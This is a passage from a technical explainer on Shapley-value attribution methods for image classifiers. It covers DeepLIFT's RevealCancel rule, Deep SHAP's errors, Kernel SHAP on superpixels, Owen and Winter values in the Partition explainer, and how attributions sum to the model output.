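The Rescale rule can mislead more seriously when some inputs raise a ReLU's input and others lower it. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, computed as i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂), with zeros as the reference. If i₁ is 2 and i₂ is 1, the output is 1. The ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. Through the ReLU, i₁ lowers the output by 2 and i₂ raises it by 1. The first term adds 2 to i₁'s score, bringing it to 0, so i₂ gets all the credit. The Shapley values are ½ each, because changing either input alone from the reference leaves the output at 0.

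Their remedy, the RevealCancel rule, treats the upward and downward pushes as two players. Let P be the total upward push on an activation's input, N the total downward push (a negative number), a₀ the input's value for the reference, and σ the activation function. The change in output due to P is

$$\Delta b^{+} = \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(a_0+P)-\sigma(a_0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(a_0+N+P)-\sigma(a_0+N)\bigr]$$

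and the change due to N is

$$\Delta b^{-} = \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(a_0+N)-\sigma(a_0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(a_0+P+N)-\sigma(a_0+P)\bigr]$$

These are the Shapley values of the two-player game. Inputs with positive contributions split Δb⁺ using the multiplier Δb⁺/P, and inputs with negative contributions split Δb⁻ using Δb⁻/N. In the example, P is 2 and N is −1, so Δb⁺ is ½ · 2 + ½ · 1 = 1½ and Δb⁻ is ½ · 0 + ½ · (1 − 2) = −½. The network subtracts the ReLU's output, so i₁ gets 2 − 1½ = ½ and i₂ gets −(−½) = ½.

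RevealCancel does not improve the pixel scores for the two-pixel classifier with a black reference. Both pixels increase the weighted sum, so the rule groups them into one player and splits that player's share between them 2 to 1, as before.

Rescale can also be worth keeping in some layers because it passes nothing back through a ReLU that is off for both the image and the reference. RevealCancel may pass back an upward and a downward part that cancel, and if the unit was only responding to noise, that noise shows up in the scores. In the 2017 tests, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale gave worse results on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. On simulated DNA sequences, the cleanest results came from using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer.

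The common libraries do not offer this choice. Captum, Meta's explanation library for PyTorch networks, supports only Rescale, and its documentation lists RevealCancel as planned for later releases. SHAP's code for TensorFlow networks does not use RevealCancel either, according to a comment in an older copy of *deep_tf.py*. Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the original software, implements the methods of the 2017 paper, but its developers tested the current version with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14.0, which are years out of date.

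### Max pooling and products

Max pooling shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to divide the credit for a maximum, other than by using the gradient, which assigns all of it to the largest input. Lundberg and Lee proposed Max SHAP, which sorts the inputs and computes exact Shapley values for a maximum of M inputs in time that grows with M² instead of M·2^M.

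One story in Lundberg and Lee's user study was about how to divide credit for a maximum. Three men together earn a dollar for each question that the best of them answers correctly. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earn $5. Either of the first two could have earned the first $4 alone, so the Shapley value splits that part equally between them and gives the last dollar to the first man, which makes the shares $3, $2 and $0. A max-pooling window with the values 5, 4 and 0 and a reference of zeros has the same Shapley values.

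The max-pooling code in SHAP's TensorFlow file and in Captum instead gives the whole change in a window's maximum to one position. If the maximum is higher for the image than for the reference, the position with the image's maximum gets the increase. If it is lower, the position with the reference's maximum gets the decrease. The three positions in the window above would get 5, 0 and 0. The total is still correct, but Max SHAP was meant to replace this allocation.

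SHAP's README lists "max" among the components for which the library uses Shapley equations, along with softmax, products and divisions. That description is fair for operations on two inputs, but it does not fit the max-pooling code. Captum's code, which follows SHAP's here, applies the two-player Shapley formula to products, quotients, and the larger or smaller of two values. For a product ab, it credits a with Δa times the average of b's two values, and b with Δb times the average of a's.

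### One mean image or many references

Besides using the mean image as the reference, Lundberg and Lee's 2017 version of Deep SHAP derived each multiplier from a Shapley value. Let φ_a(b) be the Shapley value of input a in the single operation that produces b, and let E[a] be the expected value of a over the data. Then

$$m(a \to b) = \frac{\phi_a(b)}{a - E[a]}, \qquad \phi_i \approx m(x_i \to t)\,\bigl(x_i - E[x_i]\bigr)$$

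where a is the unit's value for the explained image and the chain rule supplies m(xᵢ→t). The purpose was to replace rules that Lundberg and Lee regarded as sensible but heuristic. For linear layers and ReLUs, the change makes no difference to DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules when both methods measure from the same reference values.

The formula compares each hidden unit's value with its expected value, while DeepLIFT compares it with the unit's value for the reference image. These two baselines can differ when the network contains a ReLU, just as the output for the mean image differed from the mean output in the earlier comparison.

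The later version compares the input with each reference separately and averages the results. For the references (0, 0) and (2, 0), it gives the two pixels scores of −⅔ and ⅔. These are much closer to the exact scores, −¾ and ¾, than the 0 and 1 obtained with the mean image, although each comparison still uses the same approximate rules.

SHAP's DeepExplainer implements the later version. In Captum, DeepLift compares the input with one reference, an image of zeros by default, while DeepLiftShap averages over a set of references and requires at least two. The DeepLiftShap documentation cites the 2017 paper and repeats that the method assumes a linear explanation model, so readers could easily think it uses the mean image. To reproduce the mean-image version in Captum, users would have to compute the mean image and pass it to DeepLift.

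### How wrong the shares can be

In every row of the earlier table, Deep SHAP's pixel scores had the same sum as the exact Shapley values, even in rows where the individual scores differed. Scores can therefore have the correct sum without being Shapley values.

The disagreement can be much larger than the difference between ⅔ and ½. Suppose the classifier is instead max(0, 9x₁ + x₂ − 9), with the same grey image and black reference. Neither pixel raises the output on its own and both together raise it to 1, so the Shapley values are still ½ and ½, whereas Deep SHAP gives 0.9 and 0.1.

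Deep SHAP can even give a pixel's attribution the wrong sign. One example is the classifier ¾x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂), applied to an image with intensities x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1½ and a black reference. The output is 1. Pixel 1 lowers the output by ½ if it is added first and raises it by 1 if it is added after pixel 2, so its Shapley value is ¼. Pixel 2's Shapley value is ¾. In Deep SHAP's calculation, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to ½, so its multiplier is 1. Pixel 1 then gets 1½ from the first term and −2 through the ReLU, for a total of −½. Pixel 2 gets 1½. The attributions correctly add up to 1, but a map would show pixel 1 as evidence against the class. RevealCancel gives the exact Shapley values here.

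Deep SHAP's scores also depend on how a network computes its output. For the grey image and black reference, the model x₁x₂ has the same Shapley values as the original two-pixel classifier, and the two-player rule for products gives its pixels ½ and ½, whereas the ReLU version gets ⅔ and ⅓. Scores can differ even between two networks that compute identical outputs for every image. If one uses a built-in minimum and the other uses the subtraction and ReLU described above, Captum's rules split the credit equally in the first and give it all to the smaller input in the second.

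The examples were chosen to make the errors visible, and they do not show how large the errors are in a trained image network, where errors from many units may cancel or build up. Measuring them would require comparing Deep SHAP scores with estimated Shapley values for the same output and references, using enough random orders in the estimate to make its sampling error small by comparison.

In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network to classify digits with 99.2% accuracy, then tried to turn images of one digit into another by erasing pixels. They ranked the pixels by their score for the original class minus their score for the target class, erased up to 157 of them (20% of the image), and recorded the change in the log-odds between the two classes. Across 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did better than the gradient-based methods. The network had no max-pooling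 layers, so the experiment could not test how DeepLIFT handles them.

Lundberg and Lee reused this network and masked 20% of the pixels in 20 images to change an 8 into a 3. They compared Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, with two versions of DeepLIFT and with LIME, an older method that also fits a simple model to altered images. They ran Kernel SHAP with 50,000 samples. They took the results as support for methods that approximate Shapley values more closely. But the change in log-odds depends only on which pixels a method ranks highest, and two methods can select the same pixels but score them very differently. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how far DeepLIFT's scores are from Shapley values. The version of DeepLIFT that did best in Shrikumar and colleagues' test also used RevealCancel, so neither result applies directly to the Rescale-only scores that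 SHAP and Captum produce.

### Cost in model passes

To explain one image for one class, the older SHAP code copies the image once for each reference and puts the copies and references into a single batch. With 100 references, the network runs forwards and then backwards over 200 images to score every pixel. The earlier exact calculation needed forward passes over 1,500 mixed images to score only four image quarters with the same number of references.

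In principle, 101 forward passes would be enough, because all the copies of the explained image have the same activations. But the copies simplify the programming. With one copy for each reference, the software can subtract one half of the batch from the other at every operation.

Computation also grows with the number of classes, since each output needs its own backward pass. The older SHAP code repeats the whole run for each class, so explaining all ten digit classes with 100 references requires running 2,000 images forward and backward through the network. Explaining 1,000 classes would require 200,000. The `ranked_outputs` setting limits the explanation to the highest-scoring classes, and choosing five reduces the total to 1,000. Kernel SHAP, with 50,000 samples per image, takes far more computation for one class, but it compares better when every class is explained, because one forward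 pass of a mixed image produces all the class scores.

Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that their extended version of Deep SHAP was about ten times as fast as methods that work with any model, and that its explanations were equally good. They judged quality by hiding features in order of attribution and measuring the change in the model's output, so this too is evidence about how the method ranks features. A rival method, DASP, approximates SHAP values by passing probability distributions through the layers instead of single activations. In 2019, Chen and colleagues noted that DASP needs many more model evaluations than Deep SHAP, but suggested that it could be used within the Deep SHAP framework to compute the values for parts of a network.

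### Reading red and blue maps

SHAP's *PyTorch Deep Explainer MNIST example* explains three digits against 100 background images. It draws a row of ten maps for each digit, one per class from 0 to 9. Red pixels raised the output for that map's class relative to the background images, and blue pixels lowered it. A pixel often has different colours in different maps. An 8 has strokes on its left side that a 3 lacks, so one would expect those strokes to be red in the "8" map and blue in the "3" map.

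The colours show how a pixel's intensity affects the class score, whether or not the pixel contains ink. In an image of a 0, the black pixels in the middle can be red in the "0" map because many of the background digits have white strokes there, and the absence of a stroke favours 0.

The network in SHAP's example ends in a softmax layer, so the pixel scores for each class add up to a difference in probability. Suppose every class has an average probability of 0.1 over the background set, and the network gives an image a probability of 0.97 for "8" and 0.01 for "3". The "8" map then sums to 0.87 and the "3" map to −0.09. A class that starts near 0.1 can't lose more than about 0.1, however strong the evidence against it, so a pale map doesn't necessarily mean that the pixels had little effect on that class's logit.

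The ten probabilities, unlike the logits, also add up to 1 for every image, so the exact Shapley values of any one pixel add up to 0 across the ten probability maps. If a pixel is red in the "8" map, it must be blue in at least one other. It may be blue in the "3" map simply because it raised the logit for "8".

Shrikumar and colleagues give another reason to explain the logits. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of two inputs, and a sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability. The reference is zero for both inputs, so the probability there is ½. If the inputs are 50 and 0, the probability rises to almost 1 and the first input gets a score of ½. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still almost 1, but each input gets ¼. The first input's score has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

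Raw logits have a drawback of their own, since a pixel that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect on the probabilities but is red in every map. Shrikumar and colleagues' solution is to subtract, at each pixel, the average score across all the classes:

$$\phi_i^{(c)\prime} = \phi_i^{(c)} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i^{(k)}$$

Here c is the class of interest and K is the number of classes. A pixel that raises all the logits equally now gets 0 in every map. The adjusted maps sum to zero at each pixel, as exact maps of probabilities do, so they show how a pixel affected one class compared with the average class.

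To explain why the network chose one class over another, such as "8" over "3", it is more direct to subtract the "3" map from the "8" map. With logits, the result is the map for the difference between the two outputs. This holds for Deep SHAP as it does for exact Shapley values, because the backward pass only multiplies and adds. Removing the class average from both maps first doesn't change the result, because the average cancels in the subtraction.

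In a colour photograph, Deep SHAP scores each pixel's red, green and blue intensities separately. Adding the three signed scores gives one score per pixel and preserves the total. In one of their figures, Chen and colleagues instead add the absolute values, which shows how much attribution a pixel received in either direction. A pixel with channel scores of 0.3, −0.2 and 0 gets 0.1 by the first method and 0.5 by the second, but only the first score has a sign that can be plotted as red for positive or blue for negative.

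## Scoring image regions instead of pixels

Adding up a pixel's scores across the three colour channels gives one score per pixel, and adding up the pixel scores in a region gives one score per region. Region totals make a Deep SHAP map easier to read, but readers may wrongly infer from them that Deep SHAP treated each region as a player. Deep SHAP never runs the network on an image with some regions intact and others replaced.

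Two other methods treat regions as players. Kernel SHAP switches a fixed set of regions on and off and fits a regression to the classifier's outputs. SHAP's Partition explainer splits the image in two, then splits the pieces the same way, scoring them as it goes. With either method, a region's score can differ from the sum of its pixel scores, even for the same image, output and reference.

### Kernel SHAP on superpixels

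Kernel SHAP can use single pixels as players, as Lundberg and Lee did with their digits. For photographs, the usual procedure starts with superpixels:

1. Divide the image into M regions. A common choice of algorithm is SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering), which groups pixels that are close in both colour and position. Users set the approximate number of regions and a compactness value, which makes the regions more regular as it rises.
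2. Choose a set of coalitions. Each one is a row of M ones and zeros, with 1 for a region to keep and 0 for a region to replace.
3. Build the image for each coalition, filling the missing regions from the reference.
4. Run the classifier on these images and record v(S), averaging over the references if there are several.
5. Fit the additive explanation model g to the recorded values by weighted least squares. The fitted coefficients are the regions' attributions.

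The on-off treatment of superpixels comes from LIME, which fills a missing superpixel with an average of neighbouring pixels. LIME's regression weights are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the regression return Shapley values, which they call the Shapley kernel. Kernel SHAP chooses the attributions that minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<M} \pi(S)\Bigl[v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

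The binomial coefficient in the denominator is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. With four regions, the weights are:

| Regions kept | Number of coalitions | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3/(4 · 1 · 3) = 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3/(6 · 2 · 2) = 1/8 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/(4 · 3 · 1) = 1/4 |

For the empty and full coalitions, the formula divides by zero. Lundberg and Lee treat their weights as infinite, so the explanation model has to match the classifier exactly in both cases. This gives two constraints:

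$$\phi_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i = f(x)$$

The empty and full coalitions together enforce local accuracy. A program can fix φ₀ at the base value and compute the last region's attribution by subtracting φ₀ and the other attributions from the model's output, which leaves only M − 1 numbers to fit. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes a shortcut for its own regression: giving the two coalitions a very large weight, such as a million, so that the constraints hold almost exactly.

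We can check the regression on the two-pixel classifier from earlier. Both one-pixel coalitions have a weight of ½ and a value of 0, so the regression minimises ½φ₁² + ½φ₂² with φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. This gives φ₁ = φ₂ = ½, as before.

With more players, the weights start to matter. Suppose there are four regions, and the output is 1 when regions 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley kernel gives the first three regions ⅓ each and region 4 nothing. If all 14 partial coalitions had equal weight, with the same two constraints, the regression would give the first three regions 5/16 each and region 4 the remaining 1/16. The attributions would still add up to 1, but region 4 would get some credit even though it has no effect on the output.

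### How many regions and how many samples

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every coalition of regions. With 14 regions there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 coalitions, which is manageable with a single reference. A background set of 100 images raises the number of classifier runs to about 1.6 million.

Pelegrina and colleagues wanted exact Shapley values to measure the errors of sampling methods against, so they used SLIC to divide each ImageNet photograph into only 14 regions and computed all the coalition values with ResNet18, a fairly small image network. They filled missing regions with grey and explained the probability of the predicted class, not its logit.

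When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, Kernel SHAP fits its regression to a sample of them. With 14 regions, a coalition of one region has 924 times the weight of a coalition of seven in that regression. Pelegrina and colleagues therefore evaluate every coalition that contains or omits just one or two regions before sampling from the rest. There are 210 of these coalitions for 14 regions but 61,256 for 247 regions, which would use up a budget of 50,000 evaluations before any random sampling began.

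Pelegrina and colleagues' own method fits a model that also includes interactions among up to three regions. On the ImageNet task it approached the exact values faster than Kernel SHAP once it had enough samples, though it can have larger errors when samples are very few. They know of no guarantee on the error of any method that estimates Shapley values by weighted least squares from a sample. Local accuracy is no help in judging the error either, because the constraints force the attributions to the right total however few coalitions the program has tried. (A penalty that shrinks small attributions to zero, which some software adds to the regression, can break the total.)

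Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, worked at a much finer scale. They divided a photograph of a brown bear into 247 regions with SLIC, at a compactness of 20, and filled missing regions with the average of 50 random images. The 247 regions can form about 2 × 10⁷⁴ coalitions. Instead of using a regression, they sampled 50,000 random orders in which to add the regions. They also estimated how much each pair of regions contributes jointly, which takes extra classifier runs. Collecting 1,000 samples took roughly an hour on a supercomputer with Nvidia A100 processors, so 50,000 would take about 50 hours at that rate.

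At the low end, *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) used five classifier runs per region when it ran LIME as a comparison method, with 100, 500 and 1,000 runs for 20, 100 and 200 regions respectively. The exact calculation with 14 regions uses about 1,170 runs per region. These studies had different aims, and none tested which number of regions works best. A practical way to choose the number is to repeat the explanation with the same regions and a new sample of coalitions. If the order of the top regions changes, there are too few samples for that many regions.

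### Summed pixel scores and a region's own score

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when three particular pixels are all present, and 0 otherwise. Whichever pixel is added last raises the output from 0 to 1. Each pixel is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a score of ⅓, and the scores of pixels 1 and 2 sum to ⅔. If pixels 1 and 2 are merged into a single region, that region and pixel 3 are each added last in half the orders, so the region gets ½ instead of ⅔.

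The gap can be much larger when regions differ in size. If a classifier needs every pixel of a 900-pixel face and a 100-pixel hand, each pixel gets a score of 1/1,000, so the pixel scores sum to 0.9 for the face and 0.1 for the hand. If the face and the hand are each treated as a single player, they get 0.5 each.

Summing the scores of a region's parts can also give less than the region's own score. Suppose a dog classifier outputs 1 if the image shows both ears or the snout, and 0 otherwise. Adding the snout raises the output from 0 to 1 in the two thirds of orders where it doesn't come after both ears, so the snout gets ⅔ and each ear gets ⅙. The ears' scores sum to ⅓, but if the ears form one region, that region and the snout are interchangeable and get ½ each.

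Adding up pixel-level Shapley values within a region is different from computing one Shapley value for the whole region. The pixel-level calculation considers every subset of pixels, while the region-level calculation only keeps or removes whole regions. Both sets of scores sum to f(x) minus the base value, and in a linear model they also agree for each region, but in a deep network they generally differ. A mismatch between Deep SHAP's region totals and Kernel SHAP's region scores is therefore not evidence that Deep SHAP is inaccurate, since the totals of exact pixel-level Shapley values generally wouldn't match those scores either.

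Both kinds of region score can hide opposing effects. For example, a superpixel might cover a crow's beak and a patch of glare beside it. If the beak adds 4 to the logit for "crow" and the glare subtracts 3.8, each independently of everything else in the image, the superpixel gets 0.2. It then ranks below a patch of sky with a score of 0.5, even though it contains the strongest evidence in the image. With pixel scores, a report can easily give the positive and negative sums separately, as +4 and −3.8. Kernel SHAP on superpixels produces no pixel scores, so the only remedy is to divide the region into smaller ones.

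In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) regard cancellation between pixels of the same object as a distortion caused by treating pixels independently, and they recommend grouping the pixels. A group score shows what the whole object contributes, but if parts of the object really push the output in opposite directions, it shows only their net effect.

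### The group rescale rule

Chen and colleagues give a rule for turning Deep SHAP scores into group scores. If every feature belongs to exactly one group, a group's score is the sum of its features' scores. Superpixels meet this condition because they cover the image without overlapping. If the pixel scores are exact, the rule gives the pair in the three-pixel example a score of ⅔ rather than ½.

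Groups that overlap need an adjustment, because a pixel in two groups counts twice. This could happen with hand-drawn masks for "head" and "beak". Groups may also leave some pixels out, so Chen and colleagues put the leftovers in a residual group. They then rescale all the group scores to restore the total. The formula in their paper has its fraction upside down, and the version that restores the total is

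$$\phi_{G_j} = \phi^{0}_{G_j}\times\frac{\sum_i \phi_i}{\sum_k \phi^{0}_{G_k}}$$

where φ⁰ is a group's plain sum. Take three pixels with scores of 1, 2 and 3, and two groups that share the middle pixel. The plain sums are 3 and 5, which add up to 8 when the pixels add up to 6. Multiplying by 6/8 gives 2.25 and 3.75, with the correct total of 6.

The adjustment is risky when scores have mixed signs. If the three pixels score 3, −4 and 3, they add up to 2, but each group's plain sum is −1. The two plain sums total −2, so the scaling factor is 2/(−2) = −1 and both groups end up with +1. The total is now right, but both signs have flipped. If the plain sums had added up to zero, computing the factor would have required dividing by zero.

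Chen and colleagues tested the rule on models that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer stage from gene activity, using known sets of genes as the groups. Several of the highest-scoring sets matched earlier biological findings, which gives some support for using the rule with genes. They did not test the rule on image regions.

### The Partition explainer and Owen values

In the Partition explainer, a region's own score always equals the sum of the scores inside it, because the explainer limits the orders in which pixels can arrive. It starts from a hierarchy of regions. By default, it builds this hierarchy by cutting the image in half across its longer side, then cutting each half the same way, down to single pixels. The pixels in one half must all arrive before those in the other half or all arrive after them, and the same restriction applies inside every smaller rectangle. The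 average marginal contribution over the permitted orders is called the Owen value.

Rashid and colleagues write the calculation as a recursion. Let T be a rectangle with halves T₁ and T₂, and let Q be the pixels already present when T's turn comes. For a pixel i in T₁,

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)$$

The two terms cover the cases where T₁ arrives before T₂ and where it arrives after. When the program stops cutting a rectangle, it divides the rectangle's marginal contribution equally among the pixels inside, so each gets [v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q)]/|T|.

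Suppose the first cut in the three-pixel example separates pixel 3 from pixels 1 and 2. Pixel 3 adds 0 if it comes before the pair and 1 if it comes after, so it gets ½. The pair also gets ½, which its two pixels share equally at ¼ each. The pair's total now matches the score it would have had as a single player. SHAP's documentation presents this as one of the method's main advantages, because correlated features in the same group get the credit they would have had as a unit.

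However, the scores depend on where the cuts fall. If the first cut had separated pixel 1 from the other two, pixel 1 would have received ½ and pixel 3 only ¼, even though all three pixels play the same role in the classifier and ordinary Shapley values give them equal scores. Cutting rectangles in half also ignores what is in them, so the first cut may run through the object of interest.

The hierarchy requires far less computation than exact Shapley values. Rashid and colleagues show that the computation for a balanced hierarchy with d levels of cuts grows as 4^d. Such a hierarchy ends in n = 2^d pieces, so this matches the n² growth given in SHAP's documentation. For 16 rectangles, four levels of cuts require 2 + 8 + 32 + 128 = 170 mixed images, plus the reference and the explained image. Exact Shapley values for 16 regions would require evaluating 65,536 coalitions.

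The number of classifier runs still grows quadratically, which is too fast to score every pixel separately. Even 1,000 runs, the most Rashid and colleagues allowed in their tests, would divide the whole image evenly into only 32 rectangles. The explainer therefore divides the image selectively. According to Rashid and colleagues, it always cuts the rectangle with the largest total score next, and each cut takes two runs. Important areas end up finely divided, while elsewhere large blocks of pixels share one score. A rectangle in which strong positive and negative effects cancel has a small total, so the explainer may reach its run limit before cutting it, leaving those effects hidden.

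### Hierarchies that follow the picture

Rashid and colleagues keep the Owen recursion and the selective cutting but replace the rectangles. Their method, ShapBPT, starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions that together have the least colour variation, with adjustments for area and perimeter. The boundaries of the resulting regions tend to follow visible edges, so a few cuts can isolate an object. They report that ShapBPT located objects with fewer classifier runs than the rectangular hierarchy, and that people in a 20-participant study preferred its explanations.

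In some of their measurements, Rashid and colleagues scored an explanation by how much it overlapped the outline of the labelled object. This favours methods whose regions follow outlines, regardless of which parts of the image the classifier uses. For the classifier that recognised huskies by the snow behind them, the correct explanation would overlap the dog very little. Rashid and colleagues also measured how the output changed as they added or removed the highest-scoring pixels, a measure that does not depend on the outline.

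Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that both rectangular cuts and SLIC regions can produce misleading Owen values because their coarse and fine regions do not fit together consistently. Their alternative finds large regions by edge detection and builds the finer levels by merging. They report better results than seven SHAP variants on five image data sets and one tabular data set.

However, their theoretical argument against Shapley's dummy axiom does not work. The axiom gives zero to any player that never changes the output, and they argue that this is unsuitable for images because a group of pixels can matter even if no pixel in it has any marginal effect. That is impossible, because if no pixel in the group changed the output of any coalition, adding the group one pixel at a time would never change it either. They are describing redundancy, where a pixel has no effect while its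 neighbours are present but has one when they are missing. Shapley values already give such pixels credit, as they did for the two inputs whose combined effect stopped at 1.

### Winter values

Strictly speaking, Owen values apply to a single layer of groups, but an image cut repeatedly in half has many layers. *Winter Values Thesis* explains that the extension to groups within groups is called the Winter value. The contributor who proposed adding Winter values to SHAP pointed out that the Partition explainer was already computing them under the name "Owen values". The documentation still uses that name, and Zhou and colleagues and Rashid and colleagues also use "Owen" for many-layered hierarchies.

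SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list the addition under version 0.48.0, from June 2025, together with a new CoalitionExplainer. The Partition explainer's trees always split a group in two, whereas the new explainer accepts hierarchies with any number of branches. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when all four regions of an image are present, and three of those regions form a group. The group and the fourth region each get ½. If the group splits three ways, each member gets ⅙. A binary tree has to separate one member first, so that member gets ¼ and the other two get ⅛ each.

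SHAP's example for the new explainer, *Simple California Demo 2.0*, uses tabular data. It checks that a flat hierarchy, with no groups, reproduces the exact Shapley values. Version 0.49.0, from October 2025, fixed how the explainer builds its tree, so any results from the earlier release are worth rerunning.

### How segmentation changes the ranking

Changing the segmentation can change how regions rank, even if the image, classifier and reference stay the same. Suppose the output gains 1 when regions A and B are both present, and gains 0.4 when region C is present. A and B each get an attribution of ½ and C gets 0.4, so C ranks last. Now suppose a second segmentation splits A into two pieces, and the output gains 1 only when both pieces and B are present. The two pieces and B each get ⅓, while C still gets 0.4 and now ranks first.

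Experiments with LIME first showed this kind of effect on real images. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that the areas LIME selected as relevant varied strongly with the algorithm. Quick-Shift, LIME's default, agreed least with the areas a person had marked, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. Agreement with a person does not show which explanation best reflected the classifier, but the variation still matters because at most one of several conflicting rankings can be the one a user is looking for.

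*LIMEcraft* (2021) identified two causes. An automatic algorithm can put parts of different objects in the same superpixel, and a little noise in the image can move the boundaries. The paper proposed letting people draw or correct the regions themselves. Kernel SHAP uses the same on-off regions as LIME with different regression weights, so it can have both problems, but we can't tell from the LIME experiments how large the effect is for Shapley values. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) studies the issue for LIME on document images.

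Fine segmentation also makes it harder to choose a short list of important regions. When Czarnecki and colleagues selected the ten highest-scoring of their 247 regions, seven were on the bear's shoulders. Their alternative method makes a region less likely to be chosen if it contributes jointly with regions already on the list. The ten regions it chose had 27% less total Shapley value than the ordinary top ten, but 67% less joint contribution among themselves, and they were more spread out across the image.

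When an explanation is tested for sensitivity to segmentation, each new segmentation usually comes with a new random sample of coalitions, so a change in the scores could come from either. With about 14 regions, one can compute all the coalitions for each segmentation, so any change must come from the regions. Region numbers do not correspond between segmentations, so the scores have to be compared by image area. One way is to choose a fixed area, such as the bear's head, and score it as a single player under each segmentation of the rest of the picture.

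## What the attributions add up to, and when they fail to

Local accuracy requires the attributions, whether of pixels or of regions, to add up to the classifier's output for the explained image minus the base value:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing)$$

For Deep SHAP, the sum includes the scores of all three colour channels. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a logit of 12.4 for "dog", and its average logit for "dog" over the background set is 1.9. The scores then have to add up to 10.5. Summing them within four regions might give:

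| Part of the image | Total attribution |
|---|---|
| Dog's head | +6.8 |
| Dog's body | +3.1 |
| Grass | +1.4 |
| Owner's hand | −0.8 |
| **Sum of attributions** | **10.5** |
| Base value | 1.9 |
| **Logit for "dog"** | **12.4** |

The head accounts for 6.8 of 10.5 points, not of the full 12.4, because the other 1.9 are the base value, which comes from the background images and belongs to no region. If the background images were all of dogs, the base value might be 11, leaving only 1.4 points to divide among the regions.

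### Where the total comes from

For Shapley values, the identity already holds within each single order of the players. Let P_k be the set of the first k players to arrive. Their marginal contributions add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[v(P_k)-v(P_{k-1})\bigr] = v(P_n)-v(P_0) = v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every order gives the same total, so averaging over orders cannot change it. The average doesn't have to weight the orders equally either. The Partition explainer leaves out most orders, and its scores still have the full total.

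Attributions that average over coalitions instead of orders may not add up to the total. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every coalition that a player could join. If a classifier outputs 1 only when three pixels are all present, and 0 otherwise, each pixel changes the output for one of the four coalitions of the other two, so each gets ¼ and the sum is ¾ instead of 1. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, point out that the Shapley value is the only efficient member of this family of averages, called semivalues.

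Deep SHAP doesn't add pixels in any order, so its total has to come from the layers. For each operation with output b, let e_b be the part of the change in b that its inputs' multipliers leave unexplained:

$$e_b = \Delta b - \sum_a m(a\to b)\,\Delta a$$

Applying the chain rule one layer at a time, from the output t back to the pixels, gives

$$\Delta t - \sum_i \phi_i = \sum_b m(b\to t)\,e_b$$

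where the sum on the right covers every operation in the network. If every e_b is zero, this reduces to the result derived earlier for DeepLIFT, and averaging over the background set gives a total of f(x) minus the average output for the references.

The equation can also help locate a fault. At any layer, one can multiply each unit's difference by its multiplier and sum the results, including any values that bypass the layer through a skip connection. The sum equals Δt until the backward pass crosses an operation with an error. The effect of an error depends on the multiplier in front of it, and errors with opposite signs can cancel.

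### Logits, probabilities and centred logits

The total depends on whether one explains the network's outputs before or after the last activation. R Project's *test DeepSHAP* (2023), a test file for an R version of the method, computes the target total both ways. For the outputs before the activation, the test requires the mean squared gap between the attributions' sum and the target total to be below 10⁻⁸, or a typical gap of about 0.0001.

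A third option is the centred logit, which is a class's logit minus the average logit of all the classes. Centring doesn't affect the probabilities, because subtracting the same number from every logit scales all the exponentials in the softmax equally. With a single reference image and three classes, the changes from reference to image might be:

| Class | Logit | Centred logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
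| Dog | 2 → 5 (+3) | 0 → 2 (+2) | 0.245 → 0.867 (+0.622) |
| Wolf | 1 → 3 (+2) | −1 → 0 (+1) | 0.090 → 0.117 (+0.027) |
| Cat | 3 → 1 (−2) | 1 → −2 (−3) | 0.665 → 0.016 (−0.649) |
| **Sum of changes** | **+3** | **0** | **0** |

Each number in brackets is the total for one attribution map. The "wolf" map adds up to 2, 1 or 0.027, depending on the scale. The "wolf" logit rose by 2 and the average logit by 1, so "wolf" gained 1 relative to the average.

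At every pixel, the attributions for centred logits sum to zero across the classes, as they did for the digit probabilities. This is because the centred logits have the same sum for every image, including mixed ones.

*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) derives this for centred logits and stresses that all classes need the same background set. If a program explained "dog" against black references and "wolf" against white ones, the two classes' scores would come from different mixed images and would not necessarily cancel.

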